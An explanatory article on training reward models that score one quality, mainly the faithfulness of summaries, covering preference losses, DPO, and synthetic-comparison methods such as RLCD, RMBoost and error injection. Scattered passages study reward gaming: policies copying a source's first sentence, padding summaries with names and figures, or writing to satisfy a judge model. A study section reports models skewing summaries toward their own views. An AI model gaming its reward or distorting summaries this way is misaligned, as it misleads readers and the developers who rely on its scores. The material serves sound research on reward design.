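# Training reward models to judge one quality, such as the factuality of summaries

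## What a reward model is and what it means to aim it at one quality

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and automatic summarisers. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model produce answers like the high-scoring ones more often. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, so developers train the reward model on examples, usually people's judgements of which of two answers is better overall.

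An overall judgement mixes accuracy with length, style and amount of detail, so some researchers have tried to train reward models to judge a single quality, the target quality. They build training examples in which one answer is better on that quality, often using a model or a program to supply the answers, the label or both. The accuracy of summaries is a convenient test case because each summary has a source document to check it against.

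### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. Many papers call this a preference pair. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model that already wrote summaries, gave it a new output layer that returned a single number, and trained it to predict which summary in each pair the human labeller had picked.

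The labels only rank answers, while the model has to return numbers. What joins the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and the preferences that people express are a noisy reflection of those strengths. Item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p=e^r$, turns this into a function of the difference between two scores:

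$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_+)}}{e^{r(x,y_+)}+e^{r(x,y_-)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_+$ the answer with the better label and $y_-$ the other one. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\text{loss}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big)$$

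Suppose the better summary currently scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.73 (the sigmoid of 1.0), and the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the label were reversed, the same scores would give it a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. If training widens the original gap to 3.0, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss drops to 0.05. Training on that pair can then reduce the loss only slightly, and most of the remaining training signal comes from pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by a small margin.

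The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would have given the same loss, so a score means nothing by itself. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The loss also doesn't account for why one summary was labeled better. If the better summary is both more accurate and longer, a reward model can fit the comparison by scoring accuracy, length or a blend of the two, and that one pair doesn't determine which.

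### How the score steers a language model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used this method with N = 64 as a stand-in for reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

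Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model in training, known as the policy, writes answers, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the bare score for this. Their reward was

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the policy and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ its probability under the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for drifting from the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) Take a summary that scores 2.0 and that the policy has come to write ten times as often as the starting model did. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the charge is $0.1\times\ln 10$, about 0.23, and the net reward is 1.77. The penalty discourages the policy from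 settling on one kind of output. It also keeps the policy's answers near the sort on which the reward model learned, and far from those the scores are little better than guesses.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning, and the algebra is short. For any reward $r$, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty has a known form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

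$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the starting model and $Z(x)$ as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Since $Z$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

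$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

Every quantity in the DPO loss is a probability from a language model, so training can update the policy directly. This matters for single-quality rewards. Researchers can test a separate reward model before they train anything against it, but with DPO a flaw in the comparisons may show up only in what the policy writes. Some studies skip the comparisons too and use as the reward the output of a fact-checker, an automatic scorer that judges whether a source or retrieved evidence supports a text.

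### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

"Accuracy" can mean faithfulness or factuality. A summary is faithful if the source document supports what it says. A statement is factual, in the strict sense, if it is true of the world. Many papers use "factuality" or "factual consistency" to mean faithfulness.

Consider an invented source text: *The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library in March. It expects to save £200,000 a year.*

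| Summary | Verdict against the source |
|---|---|
| The Mill Road library will close in March, which the council expects will save £200,000 a year. | Faithful |
| The Mill Road library will close in May, which the council expects will save £200,000 a year. | Unfaithful: contradicts the source (intrinsic error) |
| The Mill Road library, which opened in 1962, will close in March. | Unfaithful: adds what the source does not say (extrinsic error) |

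These verdicts don't depend on what is true. If the reporter got the month wrong and the library closes in May, the March summary is still faithful even though it is false, and the May summary is still unfaithful even though it gets the month right. Likewise, the claim that the library opened in 1962 may well be true.

The vocabulary goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which defines a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document does not support. It calls a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere. Later definitions are a little narrower. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) reserves "intrinsic" for contradictions, such as moving a 2020 earthquake to 2015, and uses "extrinsic"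 for anything a reader cannot verify from the source, such as a flood that the document never mentions. The two schemes mostly agree, but Maynez and colleagues classify as intrinsic a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, which the later definition would make extrinsic because the article neither states nor denies it.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, 500 from each of four systems and 500 by journalists. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, and extrinsic hallucinations were three to four times as common as intrinsic ones. When annotators looked up the extrinsic ones, over 90% turned out to be false. Those systems are long obsolete, but the figure for the journalists is still relevant. 77% of their summaries also contained something the article did not support, because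 a journalist's opening sentence often includes facts that the body leaves out. A model that learns to imitate such summaries learns to add unsupported facts without having the journalist's knowledge.

Whether a reward should penalise true additions is a choice. Maynez and colleagues thought them acceptable if they made summaries better. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also said they could help, but noted that few researchers had tried to evaluate them. The case for insisting on faithfulness is mostly practical, because faithfulness can be checked against the document, whereas checking whether an added fact is true requires outside evidence.

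### What an overall preference leaves out

Training on overall preferences makes summaries somewhat more faithful, since people don't want inaccurate ones. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers to judge a summary by how faithfully it conveyed a post to someone who could not see the post. When labellers rated coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, the policy trained on their preferences beat models that had only imitated reference summaries on all three. But the gain was largest in coverage, and the policy had also learned to write longer summaries. After a correction for length, people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in roughly 65% of cases, about 5 points lower than before the correction.

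In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5,000 of the same project's comparisons. They had GPT-4 split each summary into single facts, check every fact against the post, and judge other features such as fluency and style. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that gave a strength to each feature instead of each summary. Matching the purpose of the post was strongest, at 0.074, ahead of clarity, matching style, and fluency. Freedom from hallucinated facts came seventh, at 0.038. By the formula above, matching purpose has a 66% chance of beating freedom from hallucination.

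Having many hallucinated facts ranked last, at 0.007, so extensive invention did hurt a summary's chances. Having a single hallucinated fact ranked in the middle and made little difference either way. The ranking is only a rough guide, because the method credits every feature of the winning summary with the win, so features that tend to occur together share the credit. Still, a faithfulness reward needs to catch one wrong detail in an otherwise decent summary, and these labels carry little information about that kind of error.

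Labellers also miss errors, and no reweighting of their preferences would fix that. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in model outputs, including news summaries, while a separate group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusing to answer lowered the score the most, while factual errors and unfaithfulness to the prompt lowered it much less. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the answers through instructions hidden from the crowdworkers, and checked a subset of 300 examples themselves.

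| Tone of the answers | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Unfaithfulness, crowdworkers | Unfaithfulness, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, yet the crowdworkers found the fewest in them, although they had been instructed to look facts up. Hosking and colleagues do not claim that their own marks are unbiased. But the two columns move in opposite directions as the tone changes, which one would not expect if they had merely been stricter than the crowdworkers. Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), so a reward model trained on such scores will tend to favour confident answers whether or not they are right.

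Asking people about factuality instead of overall quality helps less than it should, because a bad general impression of an answer can lower its factuality rating. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers that belonged to a different prompt, the crowdworkers marked them as less factual, although being off topic does not make a statement false.

### Faithfulness across training checkpoints

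All of that concerns people judging models from 2023 or earlier. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) studies how a model's faithfulness changes during training. It uses 940 pairs of documents written to be identical except for one claim, which agrees with what language models generally treat as true or acceptable in one version and conflicts with it in the other. A faithful summariser reports the claim in both cases, and may add a clearly separate disclaimer. The difference between the two faithfulness rates measures how far a model's summaries are skewed towards its own views. Another language model labelled the summaries.

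They measured the gap for four open models after supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers), after DPO on preference comparisons, and after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Model | Gap after fine-tuning (points) | Gap after DPO | Gap after final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
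| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Faithfulness on the agreeable documents stayed above 95% throughout, so the models had not lost the ability to summarise.

In a second analysis, Zahraei and colleagues held the summaries fixed and varied only the checkpoint. They sampled 128 summaries per prompt from the final OLMo 3 7B model and kept the prompts that yielded at least one faithful and one unfaithful summary. They then scored every summary under the base model and under the checkpoint from each later stage. The score was the log-probability of the summary given the prompt, minus its log-probability without the prompt, divided by its length. For each checkpoint, they computed how often a faithful summary outscored an unfaithful one for the same prompt, with 0.5 meaning no preference.

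The rate stayed above 0.5 at every stage, so every checkpoint preferred faithful summaries more often than not. On documents about health misinformation, social bias and similar safety topics, it dipped markedly at the DPO stage and finished below the base model's rate. On factual and mathematical claims, and on contested political or historical ones, it hardly dipped and finished above the base model's rate. Preference training therefore weakened the preference for faithful summaries only on the safety topics, where the comparisons presumably favoured something other than faithfulness.

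They also ran the released Tulu 3 reward model on 1,880 pairs of answers built from templates, one faithful to the source and one not. The faithful answer scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested subjects and 78.6% on safety topics, but in only 23.1% of the 104 pairs where the source made a false factual claim. The last figure is probably so low because faithfulness conflicts with factuality in those pairs, and the model favored factuality. Anyone building a reward for "factuality" has to decide whether to score such cases on faithfulness to the source or on factual accuracy.

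These percentages depend on how one makes the pairs. When real model outputs replaced templates, the average score difference on safety topics became slightly negative, but not significantly (p = 0.49). Zahraei and colleagues attribute the disagreement to writing quality, an off-target quality that the reward should ignore. They explain that the unfaithful outputs were fluent, well-organised corrections, and that the high score this earned outweighed the target quality.

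The study does not establish that the DPO algorithm itself is responsible, since another method might have learned the same thing from the same comparisons. Changing the comparisons did narrow the gap, from 21.6 to 10.7 points (both measured without the system prompt used for the table). The team reran only the DPO stage of the 8B Tulu model, using 1,119 comparisons in which the better answer was a faithful summary of a conflicting source. This run trained the policy directly, and a small reward model for faithfulness was used only to filter the comparisons. Nobody measured whether the retraining reduced safety or general ability.

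### What a single-quality reward has to do

That rerun is a small example of a longer process. Researchers first make comparisons between answers that differ in the target quality. They then train a reward model on these comparisons and optimise the policy against it, or use DPO to train the policy on the comparisons directly. Stiennon and colleagues followed the same steps for overall quality. The main novelty is in the first step, where a planned difference between the two answers replaces a labeller's general impression.

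The resulting reward must respond to the target quality and ignore the rest. In the library example, changing March to May should sharply lower a faithfulness score. Rewording the faithful summary, or doubling its length without adding a claim, should barely change the score, so the Bradley–Terry difference should be near zero and the probability near 0.5. A reward can easily penalize the wrong month and still change with wording or length. If the faithful answers in the training comparisons are also shorter, a reward that favors short answers will fit the labels as well as one that favors faithful answers.

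Even a reward that does both on every test pair may fail when a policy is optimised against it, because the policy can produce answers that no one thought to test. Maynez and colleagues pointed out the simplest such answer in 2020, which is to copy the document's first sentence. The document always supports that sentence, so the summary is perfectly faithful.

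## Comparisons made by prompting a model for better and worse answers

In most comparisons, a person or a model judges two finished answers. In one family of methods, the developer instead prompts a language model to write a better answer and a worse one, and labels them by which prompt produced them, so nobody has to judge them afterwards. This approach looks well suited to training a reward model on a single quality, because the prompts can name that quality. However, a model asked for an inaccurate summary may also change the tone, length and amount of detail.

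### RLCD: two prompts that differ by a word or two

Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD) dates from 2023, when the main alternative to human labels was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, a language model answers the same prompt twice and a model, often the same one, judges which answer is better. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) objected that two answers to one prompt are often about equally good. In one of their examples, both answers helped a user to smear someone, and the judge gave one of them a 58% chance of being better, so the label was mostly noise.

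RLCD instead builds two versions of each prompt. To train for harmlessness, one version marks the coming reply as a "harmless response" and the other as a "harmful response". The model answers both, and RLCD labels the first answer as the better one. Yang and colleagues did this for about 40,000 conversations per task, trained a separate reward model on the pairs, and then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model by reinforcement learning. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) later concluded similarly that preference training in general can succeed even when the preferred answers are weak.

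Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the pair of prompts. The prompts should make the answers differ as much as possible in the target quality, and their wording should otherwise match as closely as possible so that the answers differ little in anything else. Yang and colleagues advise putting more effort into matching the wording, because they found that even a small hint produced a large contrast. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same idea to train models to reason. It gives the same model a correct hint and a wrong hint in an identical format, so that any change in style caused merely by having a hint cancels out.

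The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model trained with RLCD to another model, over 1,000 test prompts per comparison. The "relabelled" rows use RLCD's pairs of answers, but a judge chose the labels.

| Rival | Model that wrote the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | LLaMA-7B | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| RLAIF | LLaMA-30B | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
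| RLCD, relabelled | LLaMA-7B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| RLCD, relabelled | LLaMA-30B | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

With the 7B model, RLCD, which takes the label from the prompt, worked far better than RLAIF, which asks a judge. With the 30B model, most of that advantage disappeared, and GPT-4 rated RLAIF's story outlines clearly higher. Human raters put RLCD only level with RLAIF or slightly ahead at 30B. Current models are much better judges than LLaMA-30B, so avoiding the judge is a weaker reason to use RLCD now than it was in 2023. The remaining reason is the control it gives over how the two answers differ.

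The reward models predicted human preferences poorly. On 2,000 pairs with human labels, the 7B version of RLCD agreed with people 52.4% of the time on harmlessness, barely better than chance, and 64.4% on helpfulness. The corresponding figures for RLAIF were 35.6% and 60.6%. RLCD's low agreement is probably partly because it gets reliable labels by making the two answers very different, whereas many human-labelled pairs are similar. A faithfulness reward model would have the same difficulty with two summaries that differ only in one wrong month.

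Two results from the harmlessness work show how literally training follows the contrast between prompts. Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness from their prompts after the trained model learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". In a separate run, they used prompts that specified only harmlessness, whereas some of the main prompts had also specified helpfulness. The resulting model still beat RLAIF in 80.3% of GPT-4's comparisons, but its replies often had nothing to do with the conversation. The narrowed prompts did not require relevance, and irrelevant replies are rarely harmful.

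### RMBoost: improving or corrupting a finished answer

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the idea of choosing the label in advance but makes the second answer depend on the first. A language model writes one answer as usual, and the program then decides whether the second should be better or worse. The model receives the first answer, this decision and a list of aspects of quality, and writes the second answer to match. For summaries of Reddit posts, the aspects were coherence, accuracy and coverage. The prompt for a worse summary was an instruction to pick a few of these aspects and write a summary that was worse in them.

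Shen and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2-L to write the pairs and trained separate reward models on them. The datasets were QA Feedback (questions answered from Wikipedia passages), Ultra Feedback (general instructions) and TL;DR (the Reddit comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues). The baselines were RLAIF, RLCD and West-of-N, which pairs the best- and worst-scoring answers from a pool. The table gives the percentage of held-out human TL;DR labels that each reward model predicted correctly.

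| Training comparisons | Gemini-Nano-1 | Gemini-Nano-2 | PaLM 2-XXS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 74.61 | 80.47 | 71.48 |
| RLAIF | 68.75 | 71.48 | 63.28 |
| West-of-N | 70.31 | 71.88 | 64.45 |
| RLCD | 70.70 | 73.83 | 67.67 |
| RMBoost | 71.48 | 73.44 | 66.80 |
| Human + RLAIF | 73.83 | 79.69 | 70.31 |
| Human + West-of-N | 75.00 | 80.08 | 71.09 |
| Human + RLCD | 76.56 | 81.26 | 72.27 |
| Human + RMBoost | 77.34 | 82.81 | 72.66 |

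No synthetic set matched the human comparisons when used alone. Adding RLCD or RMBoost pairs to the human comparisons raised accuracy for all three reward models, while adding RLAIF pairs lowered it. On the other datasets, the gains depended on the reward model. Adding RMBoost pairs raised Gemini-Nano-1's accuracy from 63.67% to 67.97% on QA Feedback and from 79.69% to 90.23% on Ultra Feedback. Gemini-Nano-2 gained only about 1 point on each from RMBoost pairs, and its accuracy on QA Feedback fell slightly with RLCD pairs. In a pilot on QA Feedback, adding seven synthetic pairs for every human one made the reward model worse.

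The ranking of RMBoost above RLCD is much less certain. All but two of the accuracies in the table are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that Shen and colleagues tested on 256 comparisons rather than the full test set of more than 83,000. If so, each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and RMBoost's lead over RLCD in the first column amounts to two comparisons. The RLCD baseline also differed from the original method, which used prompts that contrast in only a word or two. The baseline's prompts were long descriptions of a good and a bad summary, covering coherence, accuracy and coverage together.

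These numbers have a more basic problem for a factuality reward, because a reward model could score well on this test without noticing wrong details. The test labels are people's overall preferences, and Hu and colleagues found that a single invented fact hardly affected those preferences.

Shen and colleagues also tested variations of the method, using Gemini-Nano-1 and the mixture of human and synthetic pairs. Replacing the named aspects with a plain request for a good or bad response lowered TL;DR accuracy from 77.34% to 75.78%. Using the human-written summary as the better answer, and having the model write only a worse one, raised accuracy to 79.30%. That variant also needs one call to the model instead of two.

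### The trade between wrong labels and unnatural text

Shen and colleagues explain the results with a re-weighting factor. Imagine ideal data, in which a model writes two answers independently and people label them without error. Training on synthetic data is equivalent to training on this ideal data with every example's loss multiplied by

$$w=\frac{P_{\text{syn}}(x,y_1,y_2,l)}{P^*(x,y_1,y_2,l)}$$

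Here $l$ is the label, $P_{\text{syn}}$ is how often the synthetic method produces this combination of prompt, pair and label, and $P^*$ is how often the same combination appears in the ideal data. If $w$ is 1 for every example, the synthetic data is as good as the ideal data. An example with a $w$ of 6 has six times the influence it should have.

Under RLAIF the answers are natural, so only the judge's mistakes make $w$ differ from 1. Suppose 98% of people would prefer the first of two summaries, and the judge reverses one label in ten. The wrong label then appears in $0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.1=11.6\%$ of cases instead of 2%, so its $w$ is $11.6/2=5.8$. A reversed label distorts training more when people's preference is clearer.

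The prompted methods replace the judge's error with a change in the text. Write $I_+$ and $I_-$ for RLCD's two prompts and $I$ for RMBoost's editing instruction:

$$w_{\text{RLCD}}=\frac{P(l)}{P^*(l\mid x,y_1,y_2)}\cdot\frac{P(y_1\mid x,I_+)}{P(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P(y_2\mid x,I_-)}{P(y_2\mid x)}$$

$$w_{\text{RMBoost}}=\frac{P(l)}{P^*(l\mid x,y_1,y_2)}\cdot\frac{P(y_2\mid x,y_1,l,I)}{P(y_2\mid x)}$$

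Each text ratio is the probability of an answer under the special prompt divided by its probability under an ordinary one. If the model writes a certain bad summary 20 times as often when asked for a bad one, the ratio is 20. RLCD has two text ratios because both of its answers come from special prompts, while RMBoost has one because its first answer comes from an ordinary prompt. When Shen and colleagues estimated the factor for both methods, the median for RMBoost was closer to 1, but its values were more spread out.

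They drop the label ratio at the front of both formulas, which is doubtful. They argue that one can make both labels equally common by adding a copy of every pair with the answers and label swapped. That balances the dataset as a whole, but people still have a definite preference between any two particular summaries. If the model was supposed to write a worse summary and failed, $P^*(l\mid x,y_1,y_2)$ is small and $w$ is large, exactly as when a judge makes a mistake. These methods avoid label noise only if the model always does what the prompt asks.

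As an optional check, Shen and colleagues had a judge compare the finished pairs and discard those where it disagreed with the intended label. It discarded about 25% of RMBoost's pairs and under 5% of RLCD's. Some of those disagreements will be the judge's own mistakes, and skipping the check left TL;DR accuracy unchanged at 77.34%. Still, the gap between the two methods is consistent with a trade-off between reliable labels and natural text. RLCD writes the bad summary from scratch, which makes it easy to tell from a good one but also unnatural. RMBoost edits a good summary, so the result stays closer to the original, but the edit more often fails to make it clearly worse.

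A $w$ of 1 is also the wrong goal for a single-quality reward, because the ideal data in the formula reflects overall preferences. On QA Feedback, for example, the better answer tended to be the longer one under both methods, and RMBoost's length ratios were closer to those in the human data. Shen and colleagues count this closeness in RMBoost's favour. That is right for an overall reward, but a factuality reward would inherit people's liking for long answers. Defining $P^*$ to label pairs by accuracy alone would fix the analysis, but the human preference data could then no longer supply the labels.

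### One source text, two pairs

The invented report about the Mill Road library can be used to compare the methods. Suppose that under both methods the better summary covers the whole report: *The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library in March and expects to save £200,000 a year.* The worse summaries below are also invented, but each is the kind of text that the method's prompt encourages. RLCD's prompts ask for an "accurate summary" and an "inaccurate summary". For RMBoost, the model has selected accuracy and coverage as the qualities to make worse.

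| | RLCD | RMBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Worse summary | The council is shutting all of its libraries because nobody reads any more! | The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library in May. |
| Factual errors | "All of its libraries"; the reason given | May instead of March |
| Tone (not factual) | Chatty, with an exclamation mark | Unchanged |
| Length (not factual) | 13 words against 20 | 13 words against 20 |
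| Specificity (not factual) | No day, month, sum or name of library | No sum |
| Coverage (not factual) | Vote and savings missing | Savings missing |
| Wording (not factual) | Almost entirely new | Same up to the last word |

These differences matter if they point the same way in most pairs. If summaries written to be inaccurate are usually vague, the reward model can learn to score specificity, and a policy trained against it would earn reward by adding names and figures whether or not the source contains them. RLCD's rule about matching the prompts only partly limits this. Prompts that differ only in the words "accurate" and "inaccurate" are closely matched, but the model that writes the summaries was trained on a lot of inaccurate writing, much of it in a recognisable style that the model may reproduce.

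RMBoost avoids the change of manner by editing, but deliberately forgoes the savings. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, rejects pairs made by deliberately adding errors, on the grounds that the reward model tends to learn the traces of editing instead of the errors. RMBoost partly avoids this problem because the edited answer can be either the better or the worse one, so knowing which answer was edited doesn't reveal the label. Improving and corrupting an answer may still leave different traces, though.

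One could narrow RMBoost by listing accuracy as the only aspect and requiring both summaries to have the same length, tone and coverage. In the example, the worse summary would then keep the savings and differ from the better one only in the word *May*. This would be nearly the same as planting an error in a good summary. Crome, a later method, also builds pairs from rewrites that target one attribute at a time.

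### Tests of narrower contrasts

Shen and colleagues report no run with accuracy as the only aspect, and Yang and colleagues never tried RLCD on factuality or summaries. Several later studies narrowed the contrast to faithfulness or factuality, but they all trained the policy directly with DPO or a variant, so none produced a separate reward model to test.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO* (Butcher, 2024) describes the method closest to RLCD. Butcher had Mistral-7B answer 1,000 questions twice, once with the instruction to "Answer concisely only using the context" and once with the instruction to "add information that is not in the prompt". He then trained the model to prefer the first kind of answer when given the question without either instruction. On a benchmark that checks whether answers add unsupported information, the share of consistent answers rose from 92.4%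 to 96.0%. Giving the untrained model the first instruction raised it only to 93.2%. The score on a test of common-sense reasoning stayed at 81.8%, so the training did not obviously harm that ability.

But the prompts break RLCD's second rule. One asks for brevity and the other for additions, so the better answers will usually be shorter. A model that learned only to write less would also score higher, because it would have fewer chances to add anything unsupported. Butcher did not report answer lengths, so the higher score could come from learning to avoid unsupported additions or only from learning to write less.

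He also argues that bad examples are easier to prompt for than good ones, since models can follow an instruction to invent things more reliably than an instruction not to. This fits his experiment on social bias, where pairing ordinary answers with deliberately biased ones improved the model, while pairing deliberately unbiased answers with ordinary ones made it worse. But in the faithfulness experiment, pairing good answers with ordinary ones did better (94.4%) than pairing ordinary answers with bad ones (93.3%).

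*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) labels summaries as better or worse by how the model generated them, rather than by the wording of a prompt. The better summary comes from beam search, which looks for the most probable text, and the worse one from random sampling. On TL;DR posts, training on these pairs raised the model GPT-J from 89.2 to 91.6 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness. However, the pairs differed in much more than faithfulness. For GPT-J, the researchers made the sampling so random that it pushed the model towards random words. The worse summaries averaged 24.7 on AlignScore, against 89.2 for the better ones, and were also much worse on every other measure.

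When Choi and colleagues replaced the random summaries with ones from greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at each step, the trained model's AlignScore collapsed to 52. They suspect the two summaries in each pair had become too similar for training to work. If they are right, that is a reason not to make pairs as alike as possible, at least under DPO. But beam search and greedy decoding also differ only modestly in faithfulness, so many of the labels may not have reflected a real difference. The result doesn't show what would happen if the two summaries were similar but one contained a definite error.

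*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) built each unfaithful text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most tokens came from a model that could see the source, and a random share came from a model that could not. A larger share moves the text further from the source, so the method aims for a share large enough to add more than a few errors but not so large that the text is too easy to reject. The method improved automatic faithfulness scores by up to 14% over earlier techniques, on tasks that included summarising news, chats and medical papers.

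In SCOPE, the better text is always the dataset's reference and the worse one always comes from a model, so the label in every pair also separates human writing from machine writing. The references are also not reliably faithful, because one of the datasets uses the kind of one-sentence BBC summaries in which Maynez and colleagues found a lot of unsupported content.

The most recent of these studies comes closest to RMBoost narrowed to one quality. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, prompted a model to add plausible false claims to correct answers to general questions. They mixed the results with ordinary comparisons, swapped the label wherever the preferred answer was less factual, and gave extra weight to pairs that differed in factuality. The rate of hallucinated answers from Qwen3-8B fell from 42.4% to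 8.4%, compared with 30.2% with standard DPO, while helpfulness dropped slightly. The rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6% for the smallest Gemma model. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers in the training data were factual and also scored the final answers, so part of the improvement may be the policy learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores as factual.

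## Comparisons made by planting factual errors in good summaries

In error injection, the developer starts with a summary they take to be accurate, changes some of its facts, and labels the original as the better of the two. RMBoost's instructions for a worse summary let the model select which qualities to make worse. With error injection, the developer decides in advance to change only the facts, so the two summaries should match in tone, length and coverage. The altered summary can be good apart from a single wrong detail.

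The label is right only if the original summary is faithful and the edit makes it less so, and neither is certain. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in most of the one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written. Some edits also leave the meaning unchanged. Because the edited summary is always labeled worse, a reward model can learn to predict the label from traces of editing.

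### Swapped words, altered graphs and edited summaries

Researchers first used error injection to train fact-checking models. FactCC, introduced in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), is a classifier that predicts whether a document supports a given sentence. To make the training data, a program picks a random sentence from an article and labels it as consistent, since an article supports its own sentences. The program also paraphrases the sentence by translating it into another language and back, and labels the paraphrase as consistent. It then adds errors to both versions, by negating them or by swapping a name, number or pronoun for another, and labels the results as inconsistent. Paraphrases occur with both labels, so the classifier can't predict the label from rewording alone.

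*A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports a weighted accuracy of 72.88% for FactCC, about 20% higher than a general-purpose inference model. It also reports that FactCC fails on summaries that heavily reword the article. This is to be expected because the classifier's training sentences came straight from the articles.

Swapping words can also produce clumsy text. *AMRFact* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore edits a summary's meaning instead of its wording. A parser turns the summary into a graph of concepts and the relations between them, a program alters the graph, and a second model writes a sentence from the result. One of the summaries is about the tennis player Martina Hingis, who tested positive for cocaine at Wimbledon in 2007 and served a two-year ban. Replacing Hingis with Anna Kournikova creates an entity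 error, and changing 2007 to 2014 creates a circumstance error. Putting the ban before the test creates an error in how events connect. The program can also reverse the verb's meaning or add a detail from outside the article. When GPT-4 Turbo rated coherence from 1 to 5, AMRFact's altered summaries averaged 3.01, compared with 2.24 for FactCC's.

AMRFact is also a fact-checker rather than a reward model, but its results help show which errors are worth planting. Qiu and colleagues retrained it without each type of error in turn and tested it on errors that real summarisers had made. Dropping entity errors, a third of the training data, lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 66.5%. Dropping errors in how events connect, under 4% of the data, lowered it to 63.4%. The margins of error are two to three points, so the exact order is uncertain, but names and numbers, the easiest facts to swap, were clearly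 not the most useful ones.

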